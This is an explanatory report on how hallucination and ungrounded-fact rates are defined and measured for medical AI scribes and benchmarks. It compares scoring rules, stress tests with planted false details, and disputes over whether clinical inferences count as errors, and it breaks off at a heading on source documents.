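# Hallucination and ungrounded-fact rates: how to measure them and use them to decide on deployment in medicine and other high-stakes fields

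## What an ungrounded fact is

An ungrounded fact is a factual statement in a language model's output that the model's evidence does not support. The term applies when the model (a program that generates text by continuing it with probable words) has material to work from, such as the transcript of a medical consultation, a patient's record or search results. "Hallucination" is a more common word, but people also use it for other faults. The ungrounded-fact rate is the share of statements in a system's output that lack support, and anyone deciding whether to deploy the system needs to know roughly how high that rate is.

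Much of the evidence comes from AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the scribes included a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. On one of these calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues classify this error as history rewritten as examination, in which the note presents what a patient said over the telephone as something a clinician saw.

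### How a model comes to write one

A language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece because it is probable given the source material and the text so far. A probable continuation is usually supported by the source, since most of what naturally follows in a note about a sore ankle concerns what the patient said about the ankle, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of automatic news summaries, traced the problem to standard training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the words of example texts. A sentence can be highly probable and still conflict with the document it summarises.

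Clinical notes commonly follow a fixed format with a section for objective findings, so a language model is likely to generate findings there whether or not anybody examined the patient. This explanation of the telephone notes is plausible but not established, because Fox and colleagues tested the products without access to their internal workings.

Speech recognition shows the mechanism in a simple form. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, contains a language model that writes the transcript, guided by an audio component. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested the large-v3 version on 42 clips of room tone with no speech, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. He explains that when the acoustic evidence is weak or absent, the model relies on learned patterns of text and produces fluent sentences, as it was trained to do. Silent clips are a much harsher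 test than a consultation, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real transcripts contain invented text. Zolkepli reduced the figure to 2.4% by retraining the model on silent audio and on clips in which a voice actually speaks the phrases it tends to invent.

The way models are scored also encourages them to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing a hard exam. If a test gives no credit for admitting uncertainty, a guess can only help, and they argue that developers train and grade models this way. The scribes' notes contain something similar to guessing. In one consultation, the patient's name was inaudible on the recording, and the note named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products left an unknown field blank or flagged it, so this case illustrates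 the tendency but doesn't show how common it is.

### Sources, claims and omissions

The *source* is the evidence an output should rest on. Evaluators have to specify it before they count ungrounded facts, because the same sentence can be supported by one source but not another. The scribes in the audit received the consultation but not the patient's record. When a patient said that a pain "started yesterday", one note gave a calendar date in August 2026. A scribe with access to the clinic's appointment system would have had a basis for that date, and one with access to the patient's record would not have needed to invent a name.

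A *claim* is one statement in an output that a reviewer can check by itself. "Two-day history of knee pain with swelling, no fever" contains four claims: the pain, its duration, the swelling and the absence of fever. An *ungrounded claim* is one that the source does not support, whether or not it is true. A paraphrase of the source counts as grounded. Maynez and colleagues also accepted anything a reader could infer from the document, but reviewers disagree about which inferences are reasonable.

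Ungrounded claims that conflict with the source are called *contradictions*. In one of the audited consultations, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded both as denied. Other ungrounded claims concern things that never came up. For example, one note recorded that symptoms disturbed the patient's sleep, though nobody had mentioned sleep. A reviewer can prove a contradiction by pointing to one line of the transcript, but has to read all of it to confirm that a subject never came up.

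An *omission* is something important in the source that the output leaves out. In one case, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice based on that diagnosis but not the diagnosis itself. Omissions can do as much harm as invented claims, but counting the claims in a note won't detect them, since a note with only one sentence has no ungrounded claims if that sentence is correct.

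### Grounding and truth

Grounding is a relation between a claim and its source. Truth, or *factuality*, is a relation between a claim and the world. The two can come apart in both directions. Suppose that a patient has been in intense pain for two hours:

| Transcript | Note | Grounded? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two hours" | two hours | yes | yes |
| "two days" (misheard) | two days | yes | no |
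| no duration given | two hours | no | yes |
| no duration given | two days | no | no |

The first and last rows are unsurprising. The third looks harmless because the note is right. Maynez and colleagues found the same thing in news summaries and called it a factual hallucination. One of their models, summarising a BBC article about the contest for mayor of London, wrote "2016 London mayoral election". The article does not mention the year, but it was correct and also appeared in the BBC's own one-line summary. Annotators found unsupported words in 76.9% of the BBC's own summaries, because journalists write these lines as introductions and include facts that the article underneath does not repeat.

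Maynez and colleagues concluded that such additions are acceptable where they improve the summary and agree with background knowledge, but acknowledged that researchers had reached no consensus. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says that they could improve a summary. This position is defensible for news but poorly suited to a patient's record, because reference works contain the year of an election but not how long a particular patient has been in pain. A model without that information can be right only by luck. Even in the news summaries, more than 90% of the additions from outside the document were wrong, though results from 2020 systems don't show how accurate current ones are.

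Some evaluators therefore check whether a statement is supported by the source separately from whether it is correct. *FActBench* (Afzal, Vladika and Matthes, 2025), a test of medical text generation, first compares each statement with the supplied document, then checks the unsupported ones against Wikipedia, because a statement may be correct even if the document does not support it. The second check can confirm a general statement about what a drug does, but not an invented blood pressure reading.

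The second row is more troubling because the language model worked correctly. Most scribes work in two stages: a speech recogniser turns the audio into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that the second stage relies mainly on the transcript, so the transcript's quality effectively determines the note's. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how errors pass from one stage to the next. They added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations, then ran the clean and noisy versions through the same recogniser and language model. The misheard "two days" in the table is one of their cases. In others, a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs was recorded as managing three or four steps, a missing "don't" turned a denied rash into a reported one, and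 the recogniser added the sentence "I take Metformin" to a transcript.

The mildest steady background noise raised the share of wrongly transcribed words by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of outputs that a grading model scored as unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. Jiang and colleagues had instructed the language model to back safety-critical statements with verbatim quotations from the transcript. That rule does not protect against this type of error, because the wrong words are in the transcript.

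Speech recognisers also add whole sentences. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in 2023, many of them from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcriptions contained invented passages. One speaker, retelling a story, said that a firefighter or some other rescuer might be coming, and Whisper added a worker who had "sustained critical shock". Inventions were more common for people who pause for longer, a symptom of aphasia, so patients with speech difficulties are at greater risk. A language model that summarised such a transcript accurately would carry the invention into the note.

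These claims are false but count as grounded if the source is the transcript. They count as ungrounded if the source is the recording, and a reviewer who listens to it can catch them. Checking against transcripts is quicker, but the resulting rate leaves out every speech-recognition error that the note repeats. The recording is only evidence of what people said, so if a patient misremembers a dose, a note that repeats the wrong dose is still grounded.

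### The rate and its names

The ungrounded-fact rate is a simple fraction:

**ungrounded-fact rate = ungrounded claims ÷ all claims checked**

In a hypothetical trial, a scribe drafts 200 notes of 30 claims each. Reviewers check all 6,000 claims against the transcripts and find 90 without support, a rate of 1.5%. This count includes claims that contradict the transcript and claims about things that never came up, even if they happen to be true. It excludes omissions and claims that repeat a transcription error.

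This quantity has no standard name. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination rate" for the frequency of unsupported statements and "groundedness" for whether statements trace back to supporting passages, and groups both under "faithfulness". Other writers use "unsupported-claim rate", or report the share of claims that are supported. *The Hallucination Dependence Index* (Gonehal, Wen and Novey) describes a single "supported-claim rate" as the usual result of clinical evaluations. A groundedness or supported-claim rate of 98.5% is equivalent to an ungrounded-fact rate of 1.5% if the reviewers checked the same claims against the same source.

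The term "hallucination" needs the most care. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any instance of a model generating misleading medical content. By that definition, the misheard "two days" is a hallucination and the lucky "two hours" arguably is not. A grounding check against the transcript would classify them the other way around. Reported rates also use different denominators. The 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues found is a share of audio clips, so it cannot be compared with a percentage of claims.

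The idea of checking a text against its source, regardless of whether the text is true, owes much to an older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misuses material from the document. One summary, for example, called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The name and the office both appear in the article, but the article does not confirm that combination. An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material that is not in the document, such as the year 2016.

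Later authors changed the definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it can't be verified from the source. If a document describes an earthquake in 2020, a summary that dates it to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds a flood contains an extrinsic one. Afzal and colleagues also call contradictions of the document intrinsic, but they reserve "extrinsic" for contradictions of world knowledge, so a correct year that the document doesn't give, such as 2016, would no longer be a hallucination of either type. Readers have to check which definitions a study uses.

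### Why support matters when other people act on the text

People read a clinical note as a record of what somebody saw, heard, measured or decided. The next doctor was not in the room and has no transcript, so that doctor takes "no swelling" to mean that a colleague looked and found none. An invented finding can therefore do harm by leading the next doctor not to check. Fox and colleagues describe a note that listed an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as already done when the clinic had yet to arrange it. Anyone relying on that note would have no reason to book the test. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a later clinician to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

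Doctors who use AI scribes report the same types of error. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians described fabricated or misrepresented diagnoses, symptoms and examination findings, although some also praised the notes as accurate and needing little editing. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* reports accounts from a webinar held by Avant, a medical defence organisation, including one of an entire neurological examination that never took place. These reports show that the errors reach working clinicians, but we can't calculate a rate from them because nobody counted the sound claims alongside the bad ones.

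Ontario's auditor general examined the output of 20 approved AI scribe vendors on two simulated consultations and warned that invented or incorrect content could lead to inadequate or harmful treatment plans, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

When a system answers a medical question from retrieved guidelines, the reader assumes that each recommendation comes from them. An unsupported sentence looks the same as a supported one. A doctor may notice a recommendation that did not come from the guidelines, but Kim and colleagues observe that patients often lack the expertise to judge.

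## Why a general factuality score does not give the rate

Developers and testing companies publish factuality scores for many language models, so a hospital choosing an AI scribe could look up the model it uses. But published figures for a single model can differ by a factor of forty. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports a hallucination rate of 1.6% on medical questions for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on clinical cases containing an invented medical detail, which the model accepted or elaborated on in 65% of runs. Both figures can be correct, since the second comes from cases built to mislead, but neither measures the share of unsupported claims in a scribe's notes.

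### What the public tests measure

The simplest benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) check whether a model can recall facts. OpenAI's SimpleQA is a well-known example. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is newer and covers health, law, business, software and other fields. The model gets no supporting document, so it has to answer from what it learned in training. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer does not lower it.

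When Artificial Analysis released the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, with a score of 67, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct (wrong, partial or declined). For Fable 5.2 this is roughly 57% (12 ÷ 21), although it gets only about 12% of all questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A small model can achieve a low rate by declining most of the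 questions it can't answer, and a model that declined everything would score 0%. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing service that uses SimpleQA, also treats "I don't know" as safe. It measures excessive refusal in a separate test, because a good hallucination score could hide it.

LongFact tests longer answers about a concept or an object, and a grader checks their factual claims against the web. The error rate is a share of the claims made, so a model isn't penalized for leaving out what it doesn't know. In 2025, OpenAI reported rates between 0.6% and 5.1% for models that could browse the web, and between 0.8% and 9.6% for a slightly larger group of models without browsing. The gap was much wider on FActScore, a related test, where the worst rate was 5.7% with browsing and 37.7% without. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the comparison suggests that a model's error rate depends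 heavily on whether it has evidence to consult.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) is the public test closest to a scribe's task. Each of its 1,719 items consists of a document of up to about 20,000 words, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. Medical documents make up 29% of the items. Three language models grade the responses. They first disqualify any response that does not adequately address the request, so refusing counts as a failure. They then pass a response only if the document supports all of it. The best model at launch scored 83.6%, but that score is now out of date. The company Vectara runs a similar leaderboard for summaries of supplied documents.

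More recent tests of support have found large differences between models. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to back their clinical claims with verbatim quotes, and the share of claims that the quotes fully supported ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%. Quotes that gave no support were rare. More often, a quote supported only part of the claim, or the claim was stronger than the quote, with "must" in place of "should".

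HealthBench, also from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading the model's replies. The criteria cover whatever the physicians considered important, including advice the reply should contain. A refusal therefore loses the points available for useful advice, and a reply can lose points without containing a false statement. A reply can also include an invented detail without losing points if none of the criteria cover it.

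### Why the scores do not carry over

A recall test checks an answer against facts about the world, but a clinical note has to match a particular consultation. *PathGround* (2026) measured the gap between these two standards. GPT-4.1 received 229 sets of genes and named the biological pathways (chains of molecular events in a cell) that each set indicated. The pathway was real in 96.7% of its claims, but the supplied genes supported only 70.8% of the claims. A test that checked only whether the pathways exist would have missed most of the errors. The model also expressed unsupported claims as cautiously as supported ones, so readers could not have used its wording to tell them apart.

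Even a test that supplies a document may not measure the rate of unsupported claims. Many automatic scorers estimate entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, found essentially no correlation (−0.058) between entailment scores and ratings for unsupported claims. An invented claim gets a normal score if it is medically plausible and conflicts with nothing in the trial record. The disturbed sleep that one scribe added to a note is this type of error.

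FACTS Grounding also passes or fails whole responses rather than individual claims. In the hypothetical trial of 200 notes, 90 of the 6,000 claims are ungrounded, a rate of 1.5%. If they are spread over 60 notes, 30% of the notes contain at least one, and the scribe would score 70% under the FACTS rule. Reading that score as a share of claims would overestimate the error rate twentyfold. The score can't be converted to a rate per claim without knowing how the errors cluster, because the same 90 claims could fall in 10 notes, for a score of 95%, or in 90 notes, for a score of 55%. *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 219 medical items from the FACTS data but labels every sentence of each response separately, so its percentages are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

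A hospital's cases will also differ from the benchmark's. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a trial in which models identified the right condition 95% of the time from complete case descriptions by physicians. When members of the public used the same models for help, accuracy was 34%. Raman and colleagues broke down the fall as follows:

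| Change from the benchmark | Accuracy afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Patients write the queries | 83% | 12 points |
| The exchange takes several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| People make the final decision | 34% | 30 points |

The split between the first two rows depends on the order of the changes, and Raman and colleagues warn that the numbers may not apply elsewhere. The numbers also concern diagnosis, which a scribe does not do. Still, the first two changes affected only the model's input, and together they lowered the score by 31 points. For a scribe, a similar change might be a move to a noisy clinic or to a specialty with unusual vocabulary.

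Most scoring rules also reward guessing, as in the exam comparison that Kalai and colleagues make. Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess earns *p* points on average, which is always at least as good as declining. If a wrong answer loses a point, as in AA-Omniscience, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing is better than declining only when *p* is above one half. The threshold for a medical record should be higher. If a wrong entry does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should fill in the field only when *p* is above 0.9.

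Ordinary accuracy tests reward guessing, so a model that does well on them may fill in an allergy that a clinician would rather see left blank. The scoring rule can also change which model ranks first. When AA-Omniscience launched, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Kalai and colleagues want the most influential benchmarks to change their scoring because they expect that adding hallucination tests would not outweigh the incentive to guess on all the others.

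Finally, benchmark designers favour difficult items, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Most consultations are more routine, so a benchmark might overestimate a scribe's errors. Other design choices push the estimate down. FACTS Grounding, for example, leaves out tasks that could require complex reasoning and uses written documents, whereas a scribe may be working from a faulty transcript. Because there are biases in both directions, no fixed correction can turn a benchmark score into a local rate.

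### Tests with planted errors

The highest hallucination rates reported in medicine usually come from studies that mislead the model on purpose. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, created 300 vignettes (short, made-up clinical cases), each with one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. Physicians validated the cases. The researchers then ran six models with ordinary settings, with a prompt designed to reduce errors, and with a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), producing 5,400 outputs.

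The models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of outputs, depending on the model. The protective prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. In the follow-up on GPT-5, a protective prompt lowered the rate from 65% to 7.67%. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the original study, so a vendor's instructions may matter more than its choice of model.

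A stress test and an ordinary test can also rank models in opposite orders. On the medical questions that ICT&health reports, GPT-5's hallucination rate was about a tenth of GPT-4o's 15.8%. On the stress test with planted details, GPT-5 did worse, at 65% compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

A stress-test rate is a conditional probability: the chance that a model accepts a false detail, given that the input contains one. To estimate how many errors this weakness causes in practice, a hospital would have to multiply it by the frequency of such details:

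**share of cases affected = share of cases with a false detail × share of those in which the model accepts it**

If one case in 200 contained a false detail and the model accepted it in 65% of those cases, about 0.3% of all cases would be affected. The one-in-200 figure is invented because the studies do not report a real one. The calculation also leaves out errors that a model makes without misleading input, which are the main concern with scribes.

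The definitions also don't match. The planted detail is in the prompt, so if the prompt is the source, a summary that repeats the detail is grounded, like the misheard "two days" in an earlier example. The model adds an ungrounded claim only when it elaborates, perhaps by explaining what an abnormal result on the non-existent test means. A scribe that silently drops something the patient said because it looked false could be making an error. The planted-detail test is more relevant to a tool that recommends treatment, which ought to question the detail. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an article on a related study, Omar recommends using this type of data to stress-test medical AI.

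The same caution applies to a widely quoted range of 29.1% to 59.0% from Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*. They used a language model to plant "hallucination traps" in HealthBench conversations and to write misleading questions about published case reports. One question is about the "CRHI" of a tumour, an index that does not exist. Sixty physicians checked the 4,695 resulting items and their 20,288 grading criteria.

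The reported rate is the share of criteria that a model failed. For the tumour question, the criteria include not accepting CRHI as a standard index and discussing kidney function. A model that rejected the index but did not mention the kidneys would still have a hallucination rate above zero, so the rate counts some omissions as hallucinations. The results also varied with the task. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model overall, failed 16.5% of the criteria on conversations and 34.6% on case reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the case reports. Lu and colleagues conclude that such models are too unreliable for autonomous clinical use. Their evidence shows that the 2025 models they tested often failed to challenge false premises, but it can't establish how often those models invent things when nobody is trying to trick them.

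### Does the model use the evidence?

A model can also produce plausible medical content without evidence. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini answered medical questions whose images were missing. The models invented diagnoses in 18% of cases, using assumptions based on the patient's demographic group. Such assumptions are often right for typical patients, so a model that largely ignores the record can still appear well grounded if the test set consists mostly of such patients.

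The Hallucination Dependence Index, or HDI, is an attempt to detect this. Gonehal and colleagues run the same prompt twice, once with the patient's evidence and once without it, and keep every other character identical. They define the index as the fraction of the hallucination in the second condition that the evidence suppresses. As a formula:

**HDI = (unsupported rate without evidence − unsupported rate with evidence) ÷ unsupported rate without evidence**

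Suppose two models each make unsupported claims at a rate of 10% when they have the evidence. Without it, the first model's rate rises to 50% and the second's to only 12.5%. The evidence removed four-fifths of the first model's unsupported claims, so its HDI is 0.8. The second model's HDI is 0.2.

A low value can mean that the second model declined to answer when it had no evidence, which is what a clinician would want. It can also mean that the model wrote much the same text both times, which suggests that it relied on what it had learned in training. Gonehal and colleagues distinguish these cases by measuring how similar in meaning the two outputs are, with low similarity suggesting refusal and high similarity suggesting recycled content.

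One study tested four models on 119 lung cancer cases, with pathology, gene activity and clinical data as the evidence. A fifth model served as the judge, and two experts provided reference labels. When the models had the evidence, the share of supported claims fell within a fairly narrow range, from 81.9% to 93.2%, while HDI ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. GPT-5.4-mini had a low HDI but an overlap of only 3.2%, so its low HDI reflected refusal.

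Gonehal and colleagues argue that the index (HDI) reverses the safety ranking that supported-claim rates would give. With evidence, 93.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims were supported, against 81.9% for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Without evidence, Gemini 3 Flash made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64.8%. This probably doesn't make Gemini 3 Flash the safer choice, because it produced more unsupported claims when both models had the evidence, and those are the claims that would end up in a patient's record. A high HDI can simply mean that a model invents a lot when it has no evidence. The index is more useful as a warning about conditions the main test did not include, such as an unusual patient or a record that fails to load.

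### Using benchmarks to choose candidates

General benchmarks can help a hospital decide which systems to test. Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a "BenchmarkCard", a short record of who wrote the cases, whether they contain all the necessary information, whether the exchange has one turn or several, and who makes the final decision. The hospital can compare each card with its own setting and give most weight to the benchmark that matches best. For a scribe, a test with supplied medical documents is more informative than a test of recall. For a tool that answers questions from guidelines, the quotation test is a closer match, and a test with planted errors can show how the tool handles a mistaken referral letter.

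If vendors disclose which models they use, a hospital could narrow ten products to three in this way. It would then run those three on its own consultations, with the settings and prompts it intends to use, and have reviewers check the notes claim by claim.

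## Deciding which statements count as ungrounded

Reviewers who check notes claim by claim first need a rule for how far a claim may depart from the source's wording. Many claims fall between a clearly acceptable rewording, such as "emesis" for "vomiting", and a clear error, such as an invented drug allergy. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to keep taking metformin, a diabetes drug, and orders an HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar over recent months. The scribe writes "diabetes", although nobody used the word. The rule determines whether that claim counts as ungrounded, and therefore affects the final rate. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction to a model reviewing suspected errors, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

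### Scales of support

Abridge, a US company that sells an AI scribe, grades each claim on five levels. The definitions below and the metformin example come from Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*. The other examples were added for this report and are set in the same imagined consultation.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | The transcript states it, and the reader has to assume nothing | "Continues metformin" |
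| Reasonable inference | Most clinicians would confidently infer it from the transcript alone | "Diabetes" |
| Questionable inference | It is plausible, but so are other interpretations | "Diabetes is well controlled" |
| Unmentioned | Nothing in the transcript indicates it | "No family history of diabetes" |
| Contradiction | It conflicts with the transcript | "Metformin stopped" |

Abridge acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about whether an inference is reasonable. It grades the harm from unsupported claims separately from how unsupported they are, so a questionable inference can be rated more harmful than a contradiction.

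*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) checks hospital discharge summaries against the patient's record and gives each claim one of four grades. A claim that conflicts with the record is a contradiction. Any other claim has no support if the evidence for it falls below a threshold. Above the threshold, it has strong support if the evidence is explicit and weak support if it is indirect. In the paper's example of weak support, a summary says the patient has diabetes, and the record shows long-term metformin use but no diabetes diagnosis. Only contradictions and claims with no support count as hallucinations, so the diabetes claim passes.

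Both scales rely on judgement for the hard cases, and people judge them differently. Annotators for *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with marked errors, could label an unsupported addition "benign" if a reader would accept it, or "questionable" if people might classify it differently. They often disagreed about when to use either label.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, replaced these labels with a logical test. A sentence belongs in the grey zone if the document implies it only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for that knowledge. In one case, an article described the golfer Jack Nicklaus collecting his sixth green jacket, and the summary credited him with six wins at the Masters. To confirm the summary, a reader has to know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

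About 9% of the 2,044 sentences fell into this class, compared with 15% that were contradicted or fabricated. Of GPT-5's sentences, 6% were unfaithful and another 16% were unclear because they needed outside knowledge or had two possible readings. Its error rate is therefore 6% or 22%, depending on whether an evaluator counts the unclear sentences as errors.

Outside knowledge is not enough to ground a claim about a particular patient. A metformin prescription, for example, makes diabetes likely but doesn't establish it, because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions, such as polycystic ovary syndrome.

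### The Augnito experiment

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rate of ungrounded statements in clinical notes depends on how inferences are treated. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and so has a commercial interest in the result. A language model wrote notes for 100 anonymised consultations from several specialties, in the standard four parts: what the patient reports, what the clinician finds, the assessment and the plan. A judge (a language model that decides whether claims are supported) then checked the notes under two sets of instructions.

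The literal instructions told the judge to mark any claim that the conversation did not directly state as a hallucination. The inference-aware instructions told it to accept paraphrases, standard summary phrases and any inference that a trained clinician would draw, and to call a claim a hallucination only as a last resort. The judge still had to reject any drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the transcript, any procedure nobody mentioned, and any contradiction. The paper sorts claims into five tiers, and the two versions of the judge differ on the second and third:

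| Tier | Example | Literal judge | Inference-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Penicillin allergy with a rash, as the patient reported | Supported | Supported |
| Paraphrase | "Nausea without emesis"; "lisinopril" for Zestril, a brand of the same drug | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Inference | Peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never named | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Overreach | Family history of colorectal cancer, which nobody mentioned | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
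| Contradiction | Allergy to sulfonamides, when the patient reported only penicillin | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the literal judge and 9.1% with the inference-aware judge. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that most of what the literal judge flagged was valid clinical writing.

The first half of that conclusion is convincing, because a rule that rejects "emesis" when the patient said "vomiting" penalizes a change in wording that keeps the meaning. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the fall came from accepting inferences, because the second judge also received a knowledge base of medical terms, diagnoses and drug names. Vachhani and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also testing the literal instructions with the knowledge base and the inference-aware instructions without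 it. The knowledge base probably helped most with synonyms such as Zestril and lisinopril.

The agreement with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper compares only average rates. If a doctor flags three claims in a note containing 30 and the judge flags three different ones, both rates are 10%. People who accept clinical inferences will also produce a rate closer to that of a judge told to accept them. Fox and colleagues, who cite the experiment, argue that neither standard is more correct than the other and that a rate means little without the instructions used to produce it.

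The paper prints one consultation in full, so readers can check some of the claims the second judge accepted. A man has burning stomach pain and has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The doctor orders tests and a drug to protect the stomach, but does not name a diagnosis. The note's assessment begins "Peptic ulcer disease", with no "possible" or "suspected", and the judge accepted this. It also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" on the grounds that the patient had normal vital signs (measurements such as pulse and blood pressure), but the transcript contains no vital signs. The judge's instructions also allow "hemodynamically stable", meaning that blood pressure and circulation are adequate, if vital signs are normal.

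The judge also accepted a plan to consider a specialist referral if symptoms persisted, because guidelines recommend it, even though the doctor had not mentioned a referral. A colleague reading the note would assume the doctor had considered one, and the patient would not know about the plan.

Vachhani and colleagues say the second judge remained strict about real fabrications, because both versions rejected the invented family history and the sulfonamide allergy. Neither claim appears in the sample note they print. The note lists a smoking history of 15 pack-years, which means a pack a day for 15 years or the equivalent, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years.

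### The dispute over inference

The case for accepting inferences is that a clinical note is supposed to interpret a conversation. Vachhani and colleagues warn that systems tuned to a literal measure will learn to leave out diagnoses and reasoning that the next clinician needs. The conversation is also an incomplete record of what the doctor thought because, as *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* points out, clinicians don't always voice important reasoning.

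That last point also supports the other side. If the doctor did not voice a diagnosis, the scribe cannot determine whether the doctor reached it, so writing it down is a guess, even if it turns out to be right.

Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, used Whisper and GPT-4o to summarise 31 emergency telephone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Two resident physicians listened to each call and rated its summary. The study defined a hallucination as information that a listener could not verify in the audio.

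The residents marked several clinically reasonable inferences as hallucinations. Some summaries described a patient's hemodynamic stability when the caller had given only vital signs or said that the patient looked pale or sweaty. Another summary named hepatic encephalopathy, brain dysfunction caused by liver failure, for a patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state. Wrenn and colleagues consider such inferences valid and warn that the hallucination scores are therefore a worst case.

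The summaries also contained errors that no clinician would defend. Several times, the referring doctor said that a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary listed it as given. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that future studies score fabrication and valid inference separately. They explain that the difference matters because the receiving doctor can use the vital signs to reach a different conclusion about stability, but can't tell from the rest of the summary whether anyone gave the drug.

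This gives a better dividing line than plausibility. If a note includes the findings behind an interpretation, the reader can reconsider it, which limits the damage. An invented finding gives the reader no such check, and further interpretations may be based on it. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (September 2026) draw a similar line. Under their rubric, a finding about a particular patient is unsupported if nobody documented it, however plausible it is, while an inference is acceptable if it is clinically defensible and appropriately qualified. They have not yet tested whether different raters reach the same verdicts with the rubric.

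In Australia, inferring unstated content can also change a scribe's legal status. The TGA, which regulates medicines and medical devices there, does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only records, transcribes and translates, and adds no clinical content beyond what the health professional explicitly stated. A scribe that generates an unstated diagnosis or treatment recommendation is a device, according to GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*. The unspoken "peptic ulcer disease" that Augnito's second judge accepted could therefore bring a product under device regulation.

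### Choosing the source documents

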